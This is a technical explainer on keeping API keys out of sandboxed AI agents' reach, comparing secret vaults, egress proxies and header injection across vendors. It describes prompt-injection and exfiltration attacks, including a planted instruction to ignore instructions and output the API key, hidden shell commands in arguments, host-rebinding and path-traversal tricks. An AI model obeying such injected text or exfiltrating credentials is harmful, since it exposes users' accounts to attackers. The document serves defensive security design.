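# Credential isolation for sandboxed AI agents: write-only secret stores, proxy injection and request re-signing

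## Why agents leak the credentials they are given

Credential isolation lets an AI agent use a password or key without holding it. An agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions. The model reads the task, picks a step such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and picks another, until it finishes or gives up. Much of this involves running code that nobody has checked, so operators tend to confine the agent to a sandbox. This is an isolated environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, with its own files and processes and restricted network access, which limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake such as deleting the wrong directory.

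A sandbox protects secrets much less well, because operators often put them inside it. Tasks worth automating tend to involve services outside the sandbox, such as a code repository, a customer database or a cloud account, and these services don't accept anonymous requests. The agent therefore needs credentials, which are data that prove to a service who is making a request. The agent can copy, print or send anything it can read in the sandbox, including those credentials.

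### How a program proves who it is

A program uses a service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other software. Each request is a message with an address, headers (named lines of extra information), and often a body of data. The program must attach proof of identity to every request, most often in a header named Authorization. Two kinds of secret can supply that proof.

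A bearer token is a secret sent with a request, and it works for whoever holds it. Most API keys are bearer tokens, as are browser session cookies and the access tokens of OAuth, a protocol that lets users give apps access to their accounts. The service looks up whose token it is and treats the sender as that customer, so a thief with a copy also passes the check. Encrypting the connection hides the token from eavesdroppers, but the token is unencrypted at both ends, where any program that records requests will record it too.

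A sender can sign a request without transmitting the signing key. The sender uses the key *k* and the request *m* to compute a signature *s* = *f*(*k*, *m*), then sends *m* and *s*. In the schemes relevant here, the service can repeat the calculation with the same key, and it accepts the request only if the results match. Nobody can recover *k* from *s*, or produce the right *s* for an altered request without *k*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) authenticates most requests this way and includes the time in *m*, so that an ordinary signed request expires within minutes. Someone who intercepts a signed request can therefore use only that request, and only briefly, whereas an intercepted bearer token gives them everything the token permits until it expires or its owner revokes it.

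The advantage does not extend to the machine that signs the requests. Computing *s* requires *k*, so an agent that signs its own requests has access to *k*, in a file or a variable, and can leak it as easily as any token.

Temporary credentials reduce this risk but don't remove it. AWS's Security Token Service (STS) issues them as an identifier, a signing key, and a session token that accompanies every request. They expire after minutes or hours. Anyone who copies all three parts can use them until then, which is long enough for a program that steals keys automatically.

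### One key and its copies

A developer who gives an agent a key to a paid mapping service often does so through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when the program starts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis from a company with its own credential vault, describes how setting a key this way once can leave several lasting copies of it in systems built to retain and retrieve data.

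The key is first copied in memory, because every program the agent launches normally inherits the variable. That includes programs that have nothing to do with maps, such as the test runner, the package installer and the library the agent just downloaded. On Linux, other processes of the same user can usually read the variable from a file the system keeps for each running program. If a script passes the key to another program as a command-line argument, the key also appears in the list of running processes, and perhaps in the shell's history file.

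Credentials can also leak through logs. A networking library in debug mode may log each request with its headers, including Authorization. Some services expect the key in the URL, so an ordinary error message that includes the failed URL also exposes the key.

Agents can leak credentials that a program prints, because agent frameworks capture standard output, the stream a program prints to, and add it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. Printing a value to check it used to be fairly safe, since the text appeared on the developer's own screen and scrolled away. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in a package for Google Workspace. A leftover debugging statement printed the user's access token and refresh token, and from then on anyone who could question the agent could ask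 it to show the tokens.

Once the key is in the context, it can spread without another mistake by the developer. The framework sends the context to the model at every step, often on another company's servers. It may also save the conversation or condense it into a memory file for later sessions. The model can copy a string from its context into anything it writes, including code, so the mapping key may be hardcoded in a script that ends up in a public repository. Deleting it from that repository helps only partly. Developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories after Chen and colleagues prompted them to, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies made by other people.

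Such accidents long predate agents. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. Kenney and colleagues quote this figure but warn that detecting a credential does not show that it was live. It is less clear whether AI makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues saw signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials and suspect that coding assistants contributed to the leaks. That share is weak evidence without the rate of AI assistance among all skills, which may be just as high.

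The last copy of the key does the harm, because it goes to a stranger's server in a request. An agent may send that request because of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The user's instructions and the text of a web page arrive in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker without access to the developer's machine can therefore put an instruction in a page, an email or a code comment and wait for an agent to read it. Kenney and colleagues cite an academic benchmark of ten defenses against prompt injection, none of which proved robust.

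*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a key can leak without the model handing it over, so a wary model may not prevent the leak. The researchers hid a shell command inside ordinary-looking data, such as the destination city in a travel request. The agent copied the data into a command line, and the shell, the program that interprets command lines, ran the hidden command before anything else. This or something similar happened with 97 of the 200 packages tested, and in 95 of those the agent had put the hidden command unquoted in its own command line. When the researchers gave the agent a tool that passes arguments as plain text, without a shell, the attack reached a flaw in the package itself in only 10 cases.

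The agent in that test ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate of nearly one in two is not an estimate for current agents. How the key can leak matters more than the rate. A command that runs in the agent's shell can read the agent's environment variables and send the mapping key away without the key ever appearing in the model's context. A larger model, gpt-4o, refused values that were recognizably code but let through values that looked like ordinary arguments.

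An agent can also leak a credential without an attacker's involvement. Kenney and colleagues list ordinary model error, alongside prompt injection, among the events that can lead to a credential being disclosed or misused.

### How often agent skills leak

Two large studies from 2026 give some idea of how common the accidental leaks are. Both cover agent skills, installable packages that extend an agent. A skill contains a file of instructions for the model and often scripts for the agent to run. The scripts typically run with the privileges of whoever installed them, so they can access that person's environment variables and credential files.

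Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They define a leak as the exposure of authentication material to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated function. For example, a weather skill can send its key to the weather service without leaking it, but printing the key is a leak.

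Keyword searches and code analysis cut the sample to 3,156 candidate skills. The researchers ran each one in a container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after planting mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments. Each credential carried a unique marker so that they could trace it. Every skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times on content with a planted attack, such as a web page telling the agent to ignore its instructions and output the API key. Manual review covered the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or any attacked run. Three reviewers judged 907 of them harmless, mostly because the skill was sending a credential where it said it would.

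The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 issues. The reviewers attributed 437 of these skills to negligence and 83 to malice. Debug logging accounts for 1,007 of the issues. The paper's headline figure of 73.5% is debug logging's share of the 1,371 issues in the negligent skills, while its share of all 1,708 is 59%. The larger total also includes backdoors and similar issues, which make up more than half of the issues in the malicious skills and endanger everything on the machine, including credentials.

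Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking in normal execution. That phrase has to be read generously, since 237 of the skills showed a leak in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because of what happened under attack.

Li and colleagues (November 2026) found a much lower figure. They examined all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub, and for this question they analyzed the code without running it. Their tool traced data from where a program reads credentials to where it prints, and flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the registry. In 433 of these, the lines around the print statement contained further evidence of a credential. A researcher read all 433 and found that only 22 printed a genuine secret. The rest printed a server name, a file path, a public identifier, a variable name, or a mostly masked key.

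The count of 22 is a minimum. Nearly all the other flagged skills, 2,075 of them, had no such evidence near the print statement. Li and colleagues checked 100 of these at random and found six real leaks, which would mean about 125 among all 2,075. In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it, so searching the nearby lines could not have caught the leak.

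Some of the conflict between the two papers is only apparent. The 73.5% figure is about how negligent skills leak, while the 22 is a count of skills that leak by printing. Debug logging could account for most leaks even if leaks were very rare. But the papers still differ on how common these leaks are. Chen and colleagues found exposure through logs and other output in 352 skills, 2.1% of their sample, whereas Li and colleagues would expect it in roughly 147 ClawHub skills, or 0.3%. Even at the top of the sampling range for the ClawHub estimate, some 280 skills, the rate Chen and colleagues found is more than three times as high.

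Running the code explains part of this. Some secrets exist only while a program runs, such as a fresh token that a service returns and the script prints with the rest of the response. Li and colleagues note this advantage of execution. Their analysis also covered only Python and JavaScript, and more than half of the skills in ClawHub contain no executable code. The registries may differ too.

The criteria probably matter as much. Li and colleagues count a leak of this kind only when the skill's code passes a real secret to a print statement. Chen and colleagues planted credentials in the environment and observed the combined output of the agent and the skill. If a hostile page contains an instruction to output the API key, an agent with a shell can print the variable itself, whatever the skill's scripts do. The reviewers counted every skill that leaked only under attack as vulnerable, and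 it is unclear how many of the 352 came about this way. Such cases would be false alarms for someone auditing skills, but not for an operator with a real key in the environment, because the key leaks either way.

The lower rate better reflects the mistakes skill authors make, and the higher rate is closer to what happens when an agent uses a skill on a machine that holds a readable key. Both are high enough to matter, because if an operator installed thirty skills at random, the chance that at least one of them prints a secret would be about 9% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher.

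### Use without possession

Both groups recommend that agent frameworks redact credentials from a program's output before it reaches the model. This takes little effort and would stop many accidental leaks. But redaction recognizes keys by what they look like, so it can miss a key that a program has encoded, reversed or split in two. It also doesn't stop a command that sends the key straight from the shell to the network. Instructing the model to keep secrets to itself doesn't reliably stop such a command either, and an attacker can supply contrary instructions.

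All these measures leave the key in the sandbox and try to monitor the ways it could get out. Kenney and colleagues divide the life of a leaked credential into five stages: its introduction, its spread, the event that triggers disclosure or misuse, the action it authorizes, and its continued use outside the agent's control. They argue that a designer can eliminate the first two stages by construction, because a reusable secret cannot be copied from a place that never receives it. They do not claim this for the later stages, since an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation.

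The agent needs the mapping service to answer its requests, but it doesn't need the key itself. A program outside the sandbox, such as a proxy that the traffic passes through, could add the key to requests on their way out. Code in the sandbox must therefore be able to make authenticated requests without the secret ever being present there.

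## Secret stores that can be written but not read

For a proxy to add a key to an agent's requests, the key must be stored where the proxy can reach it and the sandbox can't. Operators usually keep it in a secret store, a database built to hold credentials. A write-only store has an interface that accepts and replaces values but never returns them.

Such an interface lets a caller create a secret by supplying a name and a value, replace the value, list metadata such as names and dates, and delete the secret. GitHub uses this design for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something changes in a code repository. A caller who requests an organization's stored secret gets its name, the dates it was created and last changed, and a setting for which repositories may use it. Before uploading a value, the caller must encrypt it with a public key that GitHub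 supplies.

Leaving out the read operation causes little inconvenience, since someone who loses a key can usually get another from the company whose service it opens, but it makes mistakes harder to undo. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, stores each new value as a separate version, but according to E2B's *Rotating secrets*, nobody can read an older version or go back to it. To restore an earlier key, the developer has to supply it again. Without a read operation, a thief who gets into the dashboard or steals an administrator's API key can't simply download every secret.

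The designer must also keep the value out of everything else the interface returns. E2B promises in its *Overview* that neither ordinary responses nor error messages will contain it. When E2B rejects an invalid name, it leaves the name out of the error, which protects someone who pastes a key into the name field by mistake. Anthropic has a harder case because one of its calls tests a stored OAuth token by connecting to the service it belongs to. If the test fails, the caller may receive the service's response, which could contain the token. According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, the company first removes sensitive values from that response.

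### Unreadable by whom?

Some program has to be able to read a secret for it to be usable. *Manage account secrets*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes stored secrets as inaccessible through the API and the dashboard but available to the service associated with each one. "Write-only" describes one interface to a secret, and someone may still be able to read it by another route. Four properties are easy to confuse because each hides the secret from a different reader.

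Encryption on disk protects secrets from someone who steals the disk or copies the database file, but not from a program that has the decryption key. For example, Turso, a database company, publishes instructions for a local vault that encrypts every page of its file. Any program that opens the file with the key can fetch a secret with an ordinary query.

A secret store is write-only if its management interface never returns stored values. This prevents the people and programs that administer the store, and anyone who steals their logins, from reading secrets through that interface. It does not restrict programs that receive secrets from the store in order to use them.

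A tool can also keep a secret out of the model's context but still give it to code the agent runs. That code can then read the secret and send it elsewhere.

Finally, the secret can be absent from the sandbox, so that no code there can read it, whether the agent, a package author or an attacker wrote that code. Of the four properties, credential isolation requires only this one. For example, a key in a plain text file on the proxy's own machine is poorly stored but still isolated from the agent.

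### Secrets that a job can read and its owner can't

GitHub never returns an Actions secret through its interface, but a workflow that uses the secret receives the real value. Anyone who can edit the workflow can make it print the secret or send it elsewhere. GitHub's *Secure use* states that anyone with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured there. An AI agent with permission to push code to the repository can therefore read them, just as a human developer can. So can the author of any third-party component that the workflow runs, and GitHub warns that a single compromised component could reach all of them.

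The machines that run the workflows redact secrets from their logs, but mostly by exact match, so they can miss a secret that a workflow has converted to Base64, a common text encoding. GitHub advises developers to register converted and derived values as secrets too. This helps prevent accidental leaks but doesn't stop someone who is trying to steal the key. Requiring a reviewer's approval before a job can access certain secrets is a stronger measure, because a person can inspect the workflow first.

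Unlike a write-only store, AWS Secrets Manager has a read operation, which an agent with a shell and suitable permissions can call. To discourage this, AWS offers a plugin for coding agents, described in *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*. The plugin includes a wrapper script called asm-exec. The agent writes a command with references in place of secrets such as database passwords. The wrapper looks up each reference, puts the real value into the command's arguments, and runs the command as a child process. The plugin also checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs, blocks direct use of the read operation, and points the agent to the wrapper.

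In ordinary use this keeps the password out of the model's context, but the password can still appear in the machine's list of running processes while the command runs. The agent also chooses the command, and one that prints its arguments would return the password in its output unless something else removed it. A more basic weakness is that the machine needs permission to read the secrets for the wrapper to fetch them. A downloaded script could use the same permission to call the read operation itself if the check failed to recognize the call. AWS calls the plugin "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and advises operators to combine it with narrow permissions and monitoring.

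Turso's vault has the same limits. An application reads the secret from the encrypted file, gives it to a single command in an environment variable, and replaces any copies in the command's output with asterisks before the output reaches the model. It also records which secrets each command used, so that an owner can investigate later. Turso concedes that a command that can read a secret can leak it on purpose, and claims only that the model never receives the value. That claim is slightly too strong, because the sample code replaces only exact matches and would miss a Base64 copy.

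### Use without export

Keys that sign or decrypt can be kept under a stricter arrangement, in which a program gets the result of using a key but never the key itself. Engineers were using this arrangement, called use without export, long before AI agents. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and does the calculations itself, so a program that sends it a message to sign gets back only the signature. Cloud key management services offer similar operations over a network. On a developer's own computer, a small program called ssh-agent holds the private keys for logging in to remote machines and signs login challenges for other programs.

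A bearer token can't have the same protection, because the request must contain it. At most, a store can release the token only to a trusted proxy, and only for requests to the right destination.

Blocking export of a key also doesn't limit what the key can be used to sign. Any program that can reach ssh-agent, for example, can ordinarily request signatures from it. OpenAI advises developers whose agents need signed requests to keep the key in their own application and offer the operation as a function tool, which the application runs when the model calls it. The developer could then limit what gets signed by offering, for instance, a function that uploads one kind of report and none that signs arbitrary requests.

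### The vaults of Anthropic, OpenAI and E2B

Anthropic and OpenAI both run agents for other companies, and both give developers a vault for their customers' credentials. In an example from Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a developer creates a vault for a user named Alice, adds her Slack credential, and specifies the vault when starting a session (one run of an agent). E2B provides the sandbox and lets the developer choose the agent. Its secrets belong to a project, which may serve many users.

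The Anthropic and OpenAI vaults hold the same three types of credential. Two of them, a fixed bearer token and an OAuth credential, are for services that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The vendor attaches the token when it connects to the service's MCP server. The third type is for programs in the sandbox, where an environment variable contains a placeholder that a proxy replaces with the real secret in outgoing requests. E2B doesn't use a placeholder. The developer names the secret in a network rule, and the proxy adds the secret to matching requests, as described in E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests*.

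Anthropic treats five fields as write-only: the fixed token, the OAuth access token, the OAuth refresh token, the client secret (a password an application uses to identify itself to an OAuth server), and the value of an environment variable. Callers can read the rest of a credential's settings, including the variable's name and the hosts that may receive the secret. OpenAI likewise returns a credential without its secret values. An intruder who reads the remaining settings still learns which services a customer uses and where each key works.

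None of these interfaces lets anyone read a secret back, but permission to use one can be broad. In an earlier version of *Authenticate with vaults*, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use that workspace's vaults in a new session. The current version omits the warning but doesn't describe a narrower rule. A developer who serves many customers must therefore check which vault belongs to whom. If a bug attaches Alice's vault to another customer's session, that customer's agent can act as Alice. In E2B, any application with a project's API key can name any of that project's secrets in a rule.

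OpenAI has separate permissions for viewing and changing vaults, so a developer can let an application view vaults without letting it change them. OpenAI's guide does not specify which permission an application needs to attach a vault to a session.

### Rotation, deletion and revocation

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, either on a schedule or because the old one may have leaked. In E2B, the proxy looks up the current key for each matching request, so a running sandbox uses the new key from the next lookup. If the proxy has already fetched the old key for a request, that request may still go out with it. A paused sandbox also uses the new key once it resumes.

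Anthropic's sessions also pick up a new value without a restart, though its descriptions of the timing differ slightly. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced environment variables in vaults, says a session gets the new value on its next call. In the guide, Anthropic writes that it looks up credentials again "periodically". An operator who needs to rotate a credential urgently should allow for some delay.

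OpenAI handles environment variables differently. Updating the vault leaves existing sandboxes with the old credential, and the developer must start a new session to use the replacement. The developer also has to decide when to revoke the old key, which is harder when tasks are long. If the developer revokes it at the provider as soon as the vault has the new one, running sessions will start to fail. If the developer waits for those sessions to finish, a leaked key stays valid for longer.

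The vaults store an OAuth token's expiry time separately from the token. When a developer supplies a new access token without an expiry time, Anthropic keeps the old token's expiry time, whereas OpenAI clears it. Code moved from OpenAI to Anthropic could therefore leave a new token marked as already expired.

Deleting a credential from a secret store removes only the store's copy, so a thief who has another copy can still use it. Revoking the credential makes the provider stop accepting it from anyone. OpenAI warns that deletion neither revokes the token nor stops a running session, and leaves both tasks to the developer's application. According to E2B's *Deleting secrets*, deleting a secret from E2B doesn't revoke it at the provider either.

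After someone deletes a secret, E2B's proxy still forwards matching requests from running sandboxes but omits the header that would have contained the secret, so the service will probably reject them. The rules that name the secret remain. If someone later stores a different key under the same name, the proxy will start sending that key, perhaps with requests from a sandbox its owner has forgotten.

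Anthropic lets developers archive or delete a credential. Archiving erases the secret but keeps a record of the credential for audits, while deletion removes the record too. According to the company's guide, archiving and deletion take effect in running sessions without a restart, but running sessions also continue after a developer archives the vault they use. These statements seem to conflict, but the most likely reading is that a session keeps running and loses the credential the next time Anthropic looks it up. An operator who needs to cut off access at a definite time should revoke the token at the provider, which works regardless of how the vault behaves.

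### The rebinding problem

A secret store is safe only if its secrets go to the right places. Each secret has a binding, a rule that names its permitted hosts, and the proxy enforces it on each request. An intruder who can change the binding can steal the secret even if the store's interface never returns it. The intruder adds their own server to the permitted hosts, starts a session that uses the secret, and tells the agent to send that server a request containing the placeholder. The proxy finds the server on the list and swaps in the real secret, which the intruder then copies from the server's log.

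Someone who can change a secret's destination may therefore be able to read the secret. Under a stricter definition, a store is write-only for a particular person if no combination of operations available to them sends the value somewhere they can read it. A designer can come closer to this by fixing the binding when the secret is created, or by requiring anyone who changes the binding to supply the value again, which an intruder who doesn't know the value can't do.

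| Stored secret | What limits where it can go | Can someone change the limit without supplying the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP credential, Anthropic | Server address | No |
| Environment variable, Anthropic | List of hosts | Yes |
| MCP credential, OpenAI | Server address | No |
| Environment variable, OpenAI | List of hosts | No |
| Project secret, E2B | Network rules of each sandbox | Yes |
| Organization secret, GitHub | List of repositories | Yes, if the secret is limited to selected repositories |

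OpenAI's bindings are the strictest. To change the hosts for an environment variable, a developer must create a new credential, which requires the secret's value. The host list accepts only exact names, so nobody can widen it in advance with a wildcard that matches many hosts.

Anthropic protects its MCP credentials in a similar way, by locking the server address. It also locks the token endpoint, the address where it sends a refresh token to get a new OAuth access token when the old one expires. Otherwise, an intruder who changed that address would receive the refresh token.

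Callers can change which hosts may receive a secret stored as an Anthropic environment variable. In Anthropic's *Update Credential*, an older developer reference, the list of hosts and the secret value are separate optional fields, so a caller can replace the entire list without changing the value. Anthropic's newer *Update a Credential* still has both fields. The company's guide doesn't list the hosts among either the changeable or the locked settings, so someone who reads only the guide could miss this. A caller can also remove the list, after which only the sandbox's network policy limits where the secret can go.

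E2B specifies the hosts for a secret in the sandbox's network rules, not in the secret itself. Whoever creates a sandbox writes those rules, and anyone with the project's API key can replace them while the sandbox runs, using the call documented in E2B's *Update sandbox network*. A rule can cover every address ending in ".com", and E2B warns that such a rule may expose credentials to every matching destination the sandbox contacts. According to the same page, the developer's own program looks up secrets. That can't be right for stored secrets, because E2B never gives that program the value.

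E2B's advice to keep its API key outside the sandbox is important because an agent with that key could write a rule that sends any of the project's secrets to an attacker's server. The developer's application needs the key to create sandboxes, so a break-in there would also endanger every secret in the project.

The same problem occurs on GitHub without a proxy. An organization can limit a secret to selected repositories, and an administrator can add another repository to the selection without supplying the secret's value. Someone who has that permission and controls a repository in the organization can add that repository, then run a workflow there that prints the secret in encoded form.

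Solace, a company that makes messaging software, accepts the problem as unavoidable for skills in its agent product. In *Secrets and Variables*, it argues that a credential has to reach the service that needs it, so whoever writes a skill's tool configuration can send the credential anywhere. Solace therefore relies on controlling who may publish a skill and limiting which secrets the agent can look up. The argument is sound where one person writes both the reference to the secret and the address that receives it, but it doesn't apply where the store holds the address and doesn't let it be changed, as with OpenAI's.

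If bindings are fixed and a provider moves its service to a new host, the developer needs the original value to create a replacement credential, and nobody can retrieve that value from the store. Fixed bindings also have little benefit when the only people who could change them are those who supplied the secrets, since they already know the values.

Fixed bindings help more when someone steals the API key of an application that manages a vault. The thief can still do real damage by using the stored credentials through new sessions, but the abuse of the vault ends when the owner cancels the API key. If the thief could have changed the bindings, the owner would have to assume that the thief had copied the secrets, and revoke and replace each one at its provider.

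## Adding a secret to a request at the network boundary

A secret kept outside the sandbox still has to reach the service that checks it. An egress proxy adds the secret to outgoing requests, a step called injection.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent runs a script that asks the mapping service for a route. The script has no usable key, and it sends the request over HTTPS, which is ordinary web traffic (HTTP) inside an encrypted connection.

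The connection first has to reach the proxy. Most programs that make web requests check an environment variable named HTTPS_PROXY and, if it contains an address, connect to the service through the proxy there. *Agent Vault*, which introduces an open-source proxy from the secrets management company Infisical, recommends setting this variable but warns that the agent can unset it. The operator must therefore also block every route out of the sandbox that bypasses the proxy. LangChain redirects connections from its LangSmith sandboxes in the network itself, so programs need no proxy setting. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, explains that agents often run code their operators didn't write, and that some of it ignores proxy variables.

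Docker uses both methods. According to its *Isolation layers*, one proxy handles programs that follow the proxy setting and can add credentials to their requests. A second proxy applies the same network rules to all other connections but adds no credentials, even when a program that ignores the setting reaches a permitted service.

The next obstacle is TLS, the protocol HTTPS uses to hide a request's contents, including its path and headers, from everyone between the two ends. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for checking the actions of coding agents, points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look, from the network, like a connection to some IP address on port 443. A proxy that only relays the encrypted bytes can refuse a destination, but it can't add a header to a request it can't read. If it inserted extra bytes anyway, TLS would detect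 the change and the connection would fail.

The proxy therefore ends the encrypted connection itself, a technique called TLS interception. Normally a server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that links a host name to a public key. The client accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to a certificate authority in its trust store, the list of authorities it trusts. To allow interception, the operator creates a private authority, adds it to the sandbox's trust store, and gives the proxy the authority's signing key. When the script connects to the mapping service, the proxy creates and presents a certificate in that service's name. The script accepts it and encrypts its request for the proxy, which can then read the request.

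That signing key is itself a dangerous secret, because whoever steals it can impersonate any site to a program that trusts the authority, as *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) warns about a similar proxy for web browsers. Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key. Lens, a tool for managing computing clusters, gives each sandbox its own authority, which exists only in memory and disappears when the sandbox exits, according to Lens' *Credential Bindings*. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs agents in small virtual machines, uses an authority whose certificates are valid only for the hosts that receive secrets. The proxy can also avoid decrypting most traffic. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* explains that LangSmith normally decrypts HTTPS only for hosts with a credential rule.

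Once the proxy can read the request, it compares it with its rules. A rule usually names a host and may also specify a port, a method such as GET or POST, and a path. The proxy must check the host that the connection actually goes to, because sandbox code can write any host name in the request's header. If the proxy relied on that header alone, a script could connect to an attacker's server, name the mapping service in the header, and have the proxy deliver the key to the attacker. Infisical avoids this by fixing the destination when the connection opens.

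*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that releases a secret only if the request's host, method and start of the path all match those allowed for that secret. An operator might limit a GitHub token to paths under `/repos/acme/`. The path `/repos/acme/%2e%2e/%2e%2e/gists` starts that way, but `%2e` encodes a dot and two dots mean "go up one level", so a server may treat the path as `/gists`. Zhao's proxy resolves such paths before comparing them.

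Once a rule is chosen, the proxy fetches the secret. E2B's proxy looks it up in E2B's own store. LangSmith's proxy can also request it from a server that the developer runs, which suits tokens that expire quickly or belong to individual users. The proxy sends that server the destination and a signed record of which sandbox made the request. The server returns the headers to add, and the proxy caches them for a set time.

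If the lookup fails, E2B forwards the agent's request without the header, as it does after a deletion. LangChain instead rejects the request if the developer's server doesn't return valid headers. Neither choice exposes the secret, but E2B's can mislead an agent when the service also answers anonymous requests. For example, GitHub returns a "not found" error when a request for a private repository has no token, so the agent may conclude that someone deleted the repository.

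After adding the secret, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real mapping service. It must check the service's certificate, because the script receives only the certificate that the proxy made. If the proxy skipped this check, anyone who could divert its traffic would receive the key. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, a guide to a tool that manages configuration secrets, says the proxy won't add a secret to a connection that fails the check or has no encryption. E2B and Docker's *Manage credentials* likewise limit injection to HTTPS. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes adding headers to plain HTTP requests too, but anyone on the network between the proxy and the service can read a key sent that way.

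The response returns through the proxy, and the script gets its route as if it had supplied the key itself. Some proxies first remove any copies of the secret from the response, in case the service repeats what it received.

### Three forms of injection

In the simplest form, the proxy overwrites a header. A rule contains a host, a header name and a reference to the secret, and the proxy writes that header into every matching request, replacing any header of the same name that the sandbox sent. Vercel, a web hosting company that also offers sandboxes, points out that this stops sandbox code from substituting its own credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who had hijacked an agent could supply a token for their own account on a permitted service and upload the user's files there. The protection fails if the service also accepts credentials in another header.

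Overwriting authenticates every matching request, even one from a downloaded package that has no reason to use the account. It also gives the agent no obvious way to choose between two accounts on the same host. LangChain solves this second problem by letting a rule match on a header. The agent sends a dummy value that identifies an account, and the proxy adds that account's credential.

The second form uses a placeholder, a dummy value that the proxy replaces with the real secret. A request without the placeholder goes out without the secret. This lets a program decide when to authenticate, but it does little to stop a malicious package, which can usually read the placeholder from the environment and send it too. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using their own token, because the proxy has nothing to replace in that request.

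A placeholder could appear in a header, in the body or in the address, and proxies differ in where they replace it. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the proxy would replace a placeholder anywhere in the request. In the current version, the proxy replaces it only in the headers configured for that secret. The narrower rule is safer because an agent could otherwise write a placeholder into a public comment on the permitted service, and the proxy would publish the real key. *Tracekit Box* goes further and blocks requests that contain the placeholder anywhere outside its assigned header.

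Some services expect the key outside the Authorization header. Kenney and colleagues' proxy put the key in that header when connecting to an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but the service expected it in the URL and replied that the key was missing. The request failed, though the mistake exposed nothing. Other services read credentials from the request body, and Blaxel's *Proxy secrets injection* describes a proxy that can add fields to a JSON body.

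The third form is a named connector, a stored record that combines a service's address with a credential and the way to present it. The agent names the connector, and a trusted program outside the sandbox sends the request with the credential. The MCP credentials in OpenAI's vaults work this way, so an agent can call a tool such as GitHub's issue search without having a sandbox. Corvic Security Vault, the product that Kenney and colleagues tested, mixes two forms. The agent's code receives the names of its connectors but sends ordinary requests to the service, and the proxy adds the header.

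A connector can also be a proxy with its own network address. The script sends its request to that address, for example a port on its own machine, and the proxy forwards it to the service. Because the script addresses the proxy directly, nobody has to forge a certificate or change a trust store. Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* includes an example in which the sandbox calls a proxy over plain HTTP with a deliberately invalid key.

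These differences matter most for existing command-line tools, whose authors had none of this in mind.

| What the tool does | Overwritten header | Placeholder | Connector with its own address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no key | Works | Request goes out unauthenticated | Works |
| Won't start without a key | Needs any dummy value | Works | Needs any dummy value |
| Checks the key's format | Needs a realistic dummy value | Needs a realistic placeholder | Needs a realistic dummy value |
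| Encodes the key before sending it | Works | May fail | Works |
| Has the service's address built in | Works | Works | Fails |

GitHub's command-line program, gh, won't start without a key. LangChain suggests setting gh's token variable to a placeholder, which satisfies the program's check, and having the proxy write the real header later. Stripe's payment library checks that a key looks like a Stripe key, so Varlock lets a developer specify the placeholder's exact text, such as Stripe's usual prefix followed by zeros.

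Encoding causes subtler failures. In HTTP's Basic authentication, a tool joins a username and password and converts the result to Base64, so a proxy that searches the header for the placeholder's exact text won't find it. OpenAI tells developers to pass the placeholder unchanged, which rules out tools that use Basic authentication unless someone configures them to send a bearer token instead.

Overwriting a header is the easiest method to adopt for an agent that runs many unfamiliar tools. Placeholders suit the many tools that already read a token from an environment variable. Connectors take more work because the developer must change each tool's address or replace the tool with a function the model can call.

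### A GitHub request and its two lists

OpenAI illustrates the placeholder form with a request to GitHub. The developer stores a real GitHub token in a vault, names it GITHUB_TOKEN, and allows it to be used only with `api.github.com`. When a session starts with this vault, the sandbox's GITHUB_TOKEN environment variable contains a placeholder.

The agent then uses curl, a standard program for making web requests, to request `api.github.com/user`, which returns the details of the authenticated account. The command includes the header `Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN`. The shell replaces the variable with its value, the placeholder, before curl starts, so curl never handles the real token and a debug log of the request would not contain it.

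The proxy decrypts the request, finds the placeholder, and confirms that `api.github.com` may receive the token. It then replaces the placeholder in the header with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. GitHub's servers can't detect the proxy, and they reply with the account's details. The agent receives those details, but if it prints the variable afterwards, it still gets the placeholder.

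This setup has two lists of hosts. The sandbox's `allowed_domains` are the hosts it may connect to, and the credential's `allowed_hosts` are the hosts that may receive the secret. In the example, both lists contain only `api.github.com`, but they may need to differ. If the agent also has to install a Python package, for instance, it needs to connect to the package registry, which should not receive a GitHub token. With a single list, the developer would have to either block the registry or let the agent send it the real token.

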